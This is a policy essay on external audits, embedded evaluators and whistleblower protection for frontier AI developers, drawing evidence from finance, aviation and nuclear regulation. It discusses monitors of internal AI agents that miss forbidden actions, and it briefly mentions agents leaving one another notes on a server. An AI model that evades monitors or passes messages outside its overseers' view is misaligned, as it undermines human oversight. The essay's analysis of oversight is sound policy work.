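In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed the most modest of the main designs, a third-party compliance review. An outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. They describe minimal to comprehensive options for who does the review, which records and staff the reviewer can consult, and how much the public learns. If the framework requires staff to send every failed monitor test to the safety committee, a reviewer with access to the test database could discover that the team lead had kept the 12 misses from the committee. But if the framework sets no standard for monitors, a company whose monitor misses a quarter of forbidden actions can still comply fully.

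Under the auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, auditors would check a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, and choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers.

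Because audits differ in depth, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level, or AAL:

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess particular systems. The proposal recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
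- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

In the monitor example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and accept the company's assurance that it is the version in use. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to see the company's own test records, including the 12 misses. Neither could be sure that the company had not hidden a second set of records. Readers could at least learn of this risk from a label stating the level, but not from the word "audited" alone.

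The auditors would send full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues have not settled how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit, and they call for urgent work on alternative payment models.

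In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues published the third design, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators could run an agent through the live monitor and see directly what it misses. They could also read the incident logs, interview the staff who wrote them, and notice any inconsistencies between the test results, the logs and the interviews.

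The assessments would run continuously, and evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. Other industries already have permanent on-site inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and federal bank examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. Evaluators who stay a long time may come to see things as their hosts do, so colleagues who work elsewhere would periodically review their findings.

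The design is weakest on what happens when the company ignores a finding. Evaluators would report to a named senior employee, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to the government, but only as the arrangement matures, because they expect developers to resist it while participation is voluntary. That expectation is realistic, but waiting leaves the evaluator at first with less power than a financial auditor, who must write to the regulator if the company does not. An evaluator that found the 12 misses in January could publish them in its next quarterly report, unless the company redacted the number as a security risk. A sensible minimum would be a clause letting the evaluator give the authority anything the company has redacted from the public version.

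### The White House accord

Outside evaluation gained political backing in autumn 2026. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed to embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised them continuing access. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". One of its four commitments is to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator.

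Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is right. The commitment barely addresses any of the contract terms in the table.

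The companies added deadlines in December, when they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The audits have no completion deadline, so the committee could meet before any audit is finished.

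### The October dismissals

On 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the accord, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's side of the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on a commitment between AI companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Wang was a programme manager.

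*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three dismissed employees of mishandling sensitive information and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. The company did not say what the violations were, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

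The researchers sent OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a four-page reply on 8 October and also published it. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and wrote that they did not believe they had overstepped their roles by talking to outsiders. They warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access.

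Korbak and Balesni each said that OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside safety groups, though Korbak was told this only verbally and without details. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it after she asked them to. Koch adds that Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

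OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News.

These accounts are partly compatible. Wang does not deny opening the email, so the dispute is over whether that justified dismissing her. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true if the company objected to what he sent METR, or how he sent it, rather than to his speaking to METR at all. To judge this, an outsider would need evidence held mostly by OpenAI: the rule, when it took effect, what he shared, and how the company had treated other employees who did the same.

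Nothing made public since has settled the dispute. In December, OpenAI promised to hire an outside auditor, but it did not promise to keep METR or to give the auditor as much access as METR had. The contract it signs will be better evidence of whether the researchers' warning was right than anything either side has said.

The dismissals also show a gap in the proposals for outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. It does not cover the developer's own staff, whose help evaluators need to understand the company's systems. If those employees hold back information for fear of dismissal, the evaluator may not notice. The contract should also promise that the company will not punish employees for answering an evaluator's questions honestly through the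 agreed channels. If a dispute arose, the company would have to give the employee its reasons in writing and send a copy to the board committee that oversees the assessment.

### Why whistleblower laws miss evaluators

Evaluators' staff can see conduct that a whistleblower law ought to protect them for reporting. Gitau and colleagues list several examples, including a developer reporting test results selectively, misrepresenting them to a regulator, or releasing a model after an evaluation has flagged substantial risks. But most whistleblower laws regulate how an employer treats its workers, and a METR researcher works for METR, not for the developer. If the researcher reports OpenAI to the state and OpenAI ends METR's access, OpenAI has not dismissed or demoted any of its own employees.

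New York's law and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act go further than California's laws by covering individual contractors, but employees of an evaluation organisation are not individual contractors. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would leave evaluators' staff without protection against the developer. Some of these laws might stop an evaluation organisation from punishing its own researcher, but they would not stop a developer from threatening to end the organisation's access unless it takes that researcher off the project.

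The EU directive comes closer to covering this case. It protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, extends some protection to the organisations that employ them, and counts early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. It is less clear whether an unpaid evaluator is a contractor.

Gitau and colleagues propose three changes to the federal bill. The first would protect any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. The second would apply the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence the person's work for the developer, not only to the person's formal employer. The third would let evaluators sue directly in federal court when a complaint to the Labor Secretary did not suit their case.

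American law has precedents for protecting outside evaluators. It already protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. It would be better for an AI law to cover evaluators explicitly from the start than to leave the question to the courts, since the *Lawson* ruling came 12 years after the act passed.

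The first of these changes needs tighter wording. Developers let many business customers try unreleased models under written agreements, and a customer whose trial ended after a complaint could claim retaliation. Congress could limit the protection to agreements for testing, auditing or investigating a model's safety. The bill's remedies also suit evaluators badly, because someone the developer never employed cannot get a job back or claim double back pay. Evaluators lose access instead, so a court should be able to order the developer to restore it until the agreed assessment is complete.

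Contracts could provide some of this protection without new legislation from Congress. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment agreements preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, with exceptions to confidentiality and a ban on retaliation by either the developer or the evaluation organisation. They accept that this could expose developers to more liability and that defining what evaluators could report may be hard. A contractual promise is weaker than a law because the developer can refuse to include it and the evaluator has little power to insist.

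### Security, leaks and competitors

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. An embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about a valuable training method or learn how the company's engineers solve problems, and redaction can't remove that knowledge. Evaluators often work with several competing developers and may later join one. Leaks are also a concern. Somebody gave The Information material for its September article about Astra, though it may not have been any of the three researchers.

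Most of these risks are manageable. Working on site avoids one risk of working remotely, because the developer does not have to send login details or sensitive files over the internet. In American patent cases, experts examine a rival company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, where they cannot take copies and someone logs every inspection. Developers could show evaluators training methods and descriptions of unrepaired flaws in the same way. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule could delay an evaluator's move to a developer or its competitors. An evaluator under such a rule may pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who know far more and can often move straight to a competitor.

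A contract can protect technical secrets by requiring the evaluator to use company devices, banning copies and requiring a log of every file the evaluator opens. These precautions reduce the developer's need for a broad right to edit the report, and protecting secrets gives it no reason to control the evaluator's conclusions.

The legal worry, that evaluators' notes can become evidence in court, is harder to answer. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over its security consultants' report. A developer that admits evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself that a competitor avoids by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the developer about any such demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. These steps would not keep an embarrassing finding out of a lawsuit, nor should they. The unfairness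 arises because assessments are voluntary. If the law required every large frontier developer to admit evaluators on the same terms, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by refusing them.

There may not yet be enough qualified evaluators for that. Placing two at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take only 12 people, but they would need to understand frontier models about as well as the developers' own senior researchers, who earn far more than most non-profits can pay. The law could begin with the agent monitoring and security controls that caused the incidents of 2026, and add other subjects as more evaluators qualify.

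## What whistleblower programmes achieved in other industries

Reporting duties and whistleblower laws for AI are too new to have much of a record, but finance, health care, aviation and nuclear power have used similar measures for decades. Researchers have studied who uncovers wrongdoing in these industries, whether protection and rewards reduce it, what happens to the people who report it, and whether workers report more when they do not fear punishment. Some of the best-known figures are based on very few people.

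### Who uncovers wrongdoing

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded those against smaller or foreign companies, those that courts dismissed, and those that settled for less than $3 million. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. The person the press called the whistleblower was not always the first. Sherron Watkins became famous for exposing Enron, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting had already started the scandal.

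According to Business Ethics (2010), the companies' own internal governance revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, and outsiders or employees revealed the other 152. Employees were the largest group in this second category, with 17%. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) revealed 15%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC only 7%. The percentages for the ten groups add up to about 100 without the 64 internal cases, so employees must have revealed about 26 of the 216 frauds, or 12% of the total rather than the 17% people often quote.

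The true figure could be higher because, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who received the credit. An employee may also have warned the board in some of the 64 internal cases. However, all the companies settled before a verdict, so some of the alleged frauds may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas lawyers and short sellers have to search for it. Access to inside information raised a group's chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. This effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger settlements, probably because outsiders spend more on searching when more is at stake. Outsiders have less evidence to search at AI developers. A short seller can compare a company's published accounts with its customers' orders, but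 nobody outside a developer can tell from public records that a monitor missed 12 of 50 forbidden actions.

Tips played a bigger role in a much larger survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips accounted for roughly 24% of the cases, twice their share in the study of large companies. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected.

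The two figures measure different things. In 90% of the survey's cases, someone stole or misused their employer's resources, so the employer was the victim and usually wanted to know. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are closer to a developer misleading the public about a model's safety. Even when employers were the victims, they kept some frauds quiet. Employers referred only 54% of cases to the police, and about a third of those that did not refer a case cited fear of bad publicity as a reason.

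The investigators also chose which cases to submit, and ACFE accepts that these cases do not represent all fraud. Neither study can show how much fraud went undetected.

### Telling better detection from less wrongdoing

The number of known cases is the amount of wrongdoing multiplied by the chance of detecting it. A good whistleblower programme should raise the chance of detection, which increases the number of known cases, and deter wrongdoing, which reduces it.

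Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and the authorities learn of 30% of them. A new programme raises detection to 45% and deters 20 of the frauds. The number of known cases rises from 30 to 0.45 × 80 = 36, although there is less fraud. If the programme deterred 40 frauds instead, the number would fall to 0.45 × 60 = 27. An official who looked only at known cases would think the weaker programme had found more fraud and the stronger one had found less.

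Researchers need some way to separate the two effects. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in a 2023 paper, used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny, which raised the chance of detecting frauds they had already committed. By comparing these clients with other companies, the researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been about as honest as other companies.

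Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the whistleblower rewards that the Dodd-Frank Act introduced in 2010. They compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that the Act barely affected because state laws had already exposed them. The newly exposed companies became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud, relative to the others. The true reduction could be larger if the Act also made fraud easier to detect, because more of the remaining fraud would have come to light. But the two groups may have differed in other ways after the financial crisis, when many rules changed at once.

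The evidence on protection without rewards is mixed. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation made employees more likely to reveal fraud. Their test was weak because it relied on employees' share of detected frauds. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, which would have reduced employees' share even if they had revealed as many frauds as before. The law's protection was also hard to obtain, since officials dismissed most of the early complaints.

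Jaron Wilde (2017) looked at companies whose employees had complained under Sarbanes-Oxley of retaliation for reporting financial wrongdoing. These companies' accounts became less irregular than those of similar companies, and the improvement lasted at least two years. This suggests that a whistleblower can change a company's behaviour, though a company in trouble may also improve because it replaces its managers.

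### Rewards under the False Claims Act

The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. Health care produces many of these lawsuits because the government pays for so much treatment.

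Dyck and colleagues used this to test whether money encourages employees to reveal fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. But the percentages imply that only about 17 of the 152 cases were in health care and that employees revealed about seven of them. With so few cases, the true share for health care could plausibly be from 22% to 64%. An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that the rewards had not increased frivolous lawsuits.

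Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) had much more data and used court rulings that made it easier to win rewards in some parts of the United States than in others. Where the expected reward rose, people filed more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. This is the best evidence that rewards bring in useful information.

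Jetson Leder-Luis avoided having to count fraud by measuring government spending. Whistleblowers had shown that companies were improperly billing Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for four kinds of treatment. He compared spending on each with spending on similar treatments. Settlements of $1.9 billion led to savings of about $19 billion over five years, mostly because the improper billing stopped. The average lawsuit would save much less, since these were successful cases about large sums. AI has no independently recorded figure comparable to Medicare spending that would fall if developers became more careful.

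### The SEC's tips and awards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected, but only in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. The number of tips has grown, but two people sent many of them. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips, including about 12,000 from these two people. They sent more than 14,000 in 2024. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* shows that, excluding their tips, the number was flat at about 11,000 in 2023 and 2024. That number rose to about 15,000 in 2025.

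| Fiscal year | People paid | Total awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | Over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | Over $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | Over $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2024 figures come from the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and the 2026 figures from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Few recipients get close to the average award. In fiscal 2026, the SEC had paid 25 people about $88 million by August. Three of them had received nearly 90% of the money and 14 had received less than about $500,000 each, according to Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for whistleblowers. In fiscal 2025, the SEC paid 48 people and refused 275. An employee deciding whether to report should therefore expect a small chance of a large award.

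The awards also depend on how actively the SEC pursues companies. According to the SEC (2026), it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $8.2 billion two years earlier, when one case made up more than half the total. Awards follow the cases by several years, so low sanctions now will probably mean lower awards later. None of these figures shows whether there is less fraud, but they are still useful to anyone designing an AI office, which could receive thousands of messages from one person and would need a way to group them.

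### What happens to people who report

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had helped bring False Claims Act cases against drug companies that were settled between 2001 and 2009. Most were employees, and 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. The cases took about five years on average. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. Their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, yet most thought the money small compared with the damage to their careers.

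These whistleblowers had won their cases. Someone who reported a drug company and lost would have gone through the same years of stress without receiving an award. About four in ten of the people the researchers tried to interview did not take part, and their experiences may have been better or worse.

Among the employees in the corporate fraud study who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That figure is based on fewer than 20 people, so it does not establish a general rule. In 45% of the cases where an employee revealed the fraud, the employee did not give a name, which is sensible given the risk.

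Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, depending on whether unclear cases are counted. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Half of the first reports and over 80% of the last reports went outside the organisation.

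Drawing the 30 cases at random does not make them typical, because the lists contained only famous cases. Retaliation makes a better story, so it helps a case become famous. A survey of Australian public servants, which A. J. Brown's research team published in 2008, avoided this by asking thousands of employees, whether or not anyone had heard of their reports. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. Suppose that is the true rate everywhere, and that retaliation makes a case five times as likely to become famous. The share of famous cases with retaliation would then be

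(0.22 × 5) ÷ (0.22 × 5 + 0.78) ≈ 0.59.

This is within Beri and Baker's range, so their figure is consistent with a general rate of about one in five, but does not prove it. Many of the Australian reports probably concerned smaller matters than a reactor fault or a mass fraud, and employers may retaliate more when a report threatens them more. People who expected the worst retaliation may have kept silent, in which case both figures understate the risk of retaliation.

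The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reports has a similar problem. If a manager fixes a fault after the first internal warning, the employee who raised it never joins a list of famous whistleblowers. The sample therefore consists largely of people whose employers ignored them, so it cannot show how often internal reporting works. Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these limits and argue that the shift to external reporting matches other research. Their sample is more useful as a set of detailed cases than as a source of percentages. In these cases, wrongdoing had typically gone on for about three years, although most whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it.

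### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA. The government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others can report dangerous events and their own mistakes.

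NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA staff may phone the sender with questions, and they remove names and other identifying details before sharing the report. If a pilot reports an unintentional breach of the rules within 10 days, the FAA can still record the breach but normally imposes no penalty. This protection does not cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents.

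The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people trust it. A before-and-after comparison from Denmark helps explain why. In 2001 Denmark stopped punishing air traffic controllers for mistakes they reported promptly and made their reports confidential. The number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. Controllers surely did not make 65 times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from events they would previously have kept to themselves.

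It is much harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. American airline travel has become far safer since the 1970s, but airlines also introduced better engines, simulators and automatic warnings of mountains and other aircraft. No comparable country made the same changes without a reporting system. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one kind of mistake may only mean that pilots have become more worried about being penalised for it.

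Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing data showed more than 15,000 close passes between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. The system had collected the warnings, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a different kind of programme, which handles allegations. A worker who thinks a plant is unsafe can tell an inspector or call a hotline. A review board of NRC staff decides how to investigate, and the NRC writes to the worker with the result. It tries to protect the worker's identity, but does not promise to conceal it in every circumstance. Federal law forbids retaliation, and the NRC can fine a plant's owner for it, separately from any claim the worker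 brings. An allegation may well lead to a penalty for the employer, so the programme does not offer reporting without punishment.

The programme has had a clear success and a clear failure. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, found that the plant was moving hot fuel into a cooling pool in a way its licence did not allow. His managers resisted his concerns for many months. After he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the press, the plant's three reactors stayed shut for long periods, and the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent group to oversee how it treated workers' concerns. NRC staff had known about the fuel practice for years, so the regulator acted only after both an allegation and publicity.

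At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through the reactor's thick steel lid until only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. Workers discovered the hole by chance during repairs in 2002. Staff had seen and photographed rust on the lid two years earlier, but no allegation exposed the danger. The NRC had agreed to delay an inspection, partly to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Nuclear workers had better legal protection than AI workers have today, and an expert regulator with inspectors at the plant, but these advantages help little when the people who see the rust do not realise what it means.

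### What carries over to AI

Employees probably detect a useful share of wrongdoing in AI, as they do in other industries, and their share may be higher because outsiders have so little to examine. The evidence on deterrence applies less well to AI. A finance chief who invents sales knows it is fraud and can weigh the profit against the chance of exposure, but an AI executive who approves a weak monitor may sincerely believe it is good enough. Fear of whistleblowers won't deter that decision, though a report might still lead the company to correct it. Deterrence should work better against deliberate acts, such as changing "12 misses in 50" to "most attempts" or hiding a test from an auditor.

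It will also be hard to learn whether an AI whistleblower programme works, because six developers might produce ten serious reports a year, whereas a fraud study can use hundreds of lawsuits. Researchers could still measure how long reports take, how many prove accurate, and whether staff would be willing to report. An authority could run a more direct test by comparing the incidents that companies report with those its inspectors find in a random sample of logs. If inspectors found 50 reportable incidents in the sample and companies had already reported 40 of them, the reporting rate would be about 80%. Repeating this each year would separate a change in reporting from a change in the number of incidents.

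Aviation regulators' promise not to punish honest mistakes needs redesigning for AI. The FAA can offer a pilot immunity because it controls the pilot's licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and they mostly fear punishment by their employer, which a regulator's promise does not prevent. The regulator could instead offer leniency to the company, for example by waiving the fine when a developer promptly reports an accidental breach and lets officials inspect the logs, but not when the developer concealed the event or ignored earlier warnings.

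Removing names also works less well for AI developers. With thousands of flights a day, a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost anyone. A report that agents were leaving one another notes on a software server would reveal the company, and perhaps the team, to many people in the industry. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees. An AI developer may have far fewer, and only a handful of them see a given test. NASA's method would suit faults common to all developers. Once several companies had reported such a fault, an independent body could describe it without giving the details.

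The nuclear programme is the closest match to what AI needs, because it accepts warnings about dangers that break no rules, as well as breaches, and is run by a regulator with technical expertise. But the NRC can act on a warning before anything has gone wrong because a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence. California's emergency office would need new legislation for that power, though it could copy the NRC's review board and letter to the worker within months.

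### Should governments pay AI whistleblowers?

Beri and Baker want an AI office to pay whistleblowers at least the 10% to 30% of sanctions that the SEC pays, and more if sanctions are too low to provide a strong incentive. They cite economic work by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting. Both the gain and the loss are unusually large in AI. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in their own sample seemed to have a moral motive and only 27% a financial one, but just four of the 30 had used a procedure that could have paid them.

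All 26 of Kesselheim's interviewees said that money had not motivated them to sue. They had reasons to say so even if it wasn't true, and interviews with people who would have come forward anyway can't show how many others a payment would persuade. Critics still reasonably worry that payment may crowd out moral motives by making a report look like a business decision to the person making it or to colleagues. The experiments that Beri and Baker cite have conflicting results on this. The risk seems greater in AI, where researchers share unfinished results with a small circle of people who often know one another socially. A team that suspects one member of collecting evidence for a reward may write less down.

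Payment could also encourage employees to wait until a small breach becomes a large one. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025, and can also reduce them for people who took part in the wrongdoing. An AI office could copy these rules. Beri and Baker add that a reward must always be smaller than the fine, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a breach and share the profit. They would also consider limiting how much people such as auditors can receive, because their job already gives them a reason to report.

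The most serious difficulty is that AI laws rarely produce a large fine. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who would lose $2.56 million in pay and shares over two years. Suppose reporting brings a 50% chance of that loss and a 30% chance of leading to a fine. To cover the expected loss, the reward would have to be

(0.50 × $2.56 million) ÷ 0.30 ≈ $4.3 million.

For a 30% award to reach that amount, the fine would have to be about $14 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the award for a single violation would be at most $300,000. Under the SEC's rule there would be no award, because sanctions have to exceed $1 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, and even a 10% award would be $60 million, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive provides for no rewards. If the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, there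 is no fine from which to pay an award.

A percentage reward would also draw attention to the wrong cases, because it would pay well for proof that a company misled investors but nothing for an early warning that prevented a catastrophe. The SEC's programme has a mild version of this problem. In one 2025 case, it granted an award to someone who had saved investigators significant time, but paid nothing because the SEC had not collected any money when it made the order.

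Rewards based on fines therefore suit only part of AI law. They would suit cases of advanced chip smuggling, where the breach is clear and the sums are large. Bills introduced in the Senate and House in 2025 would pay for such reports on the SEC's model and make foreigners eligible, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers protection but no reward. Some AI employees can already use older laws, such as the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claims under that act that it had misled the government about its cybersecurity, and the former employee received $2.61 million. An engineer whose company lied about a monitor to win a government contract might have a similar case.

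Compensation seems better than a share of a fine when the danger reported is lawful or uncertain. Large developers could pay a levy into a fund that replaced the lost income of people who gave an authority accurate and important information. Replacing $2.56 million each for ten people a year would cost $25.6 million, or about $4.3 million for each of six developers. The SEC pays awards from a central fund, which held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, but it bases each award on the money collected in that case. An AI fund would instead need a panel to judge the value of the information.

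A panel could prefer dramatic warnings or refuse to pay for criticism of a company the government favours, so it would need published criteria and an appeals process. It should pay once officials have checked the facts, even if no harm has occurred. If the engineer's report of "12 misses in 50" led the company to replace its monitor, nobody could show that a disaster would otherwise have followed. The engineer should still qualify for payment, because the count was accurate and the company acted on it.

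Such a fund would give people less reason to exaggerate than a large reward would, because it would only restore what they had lost. It would also do less to attract people who were comfortable and had no strong moral motive, but that drawback seems acceptable.
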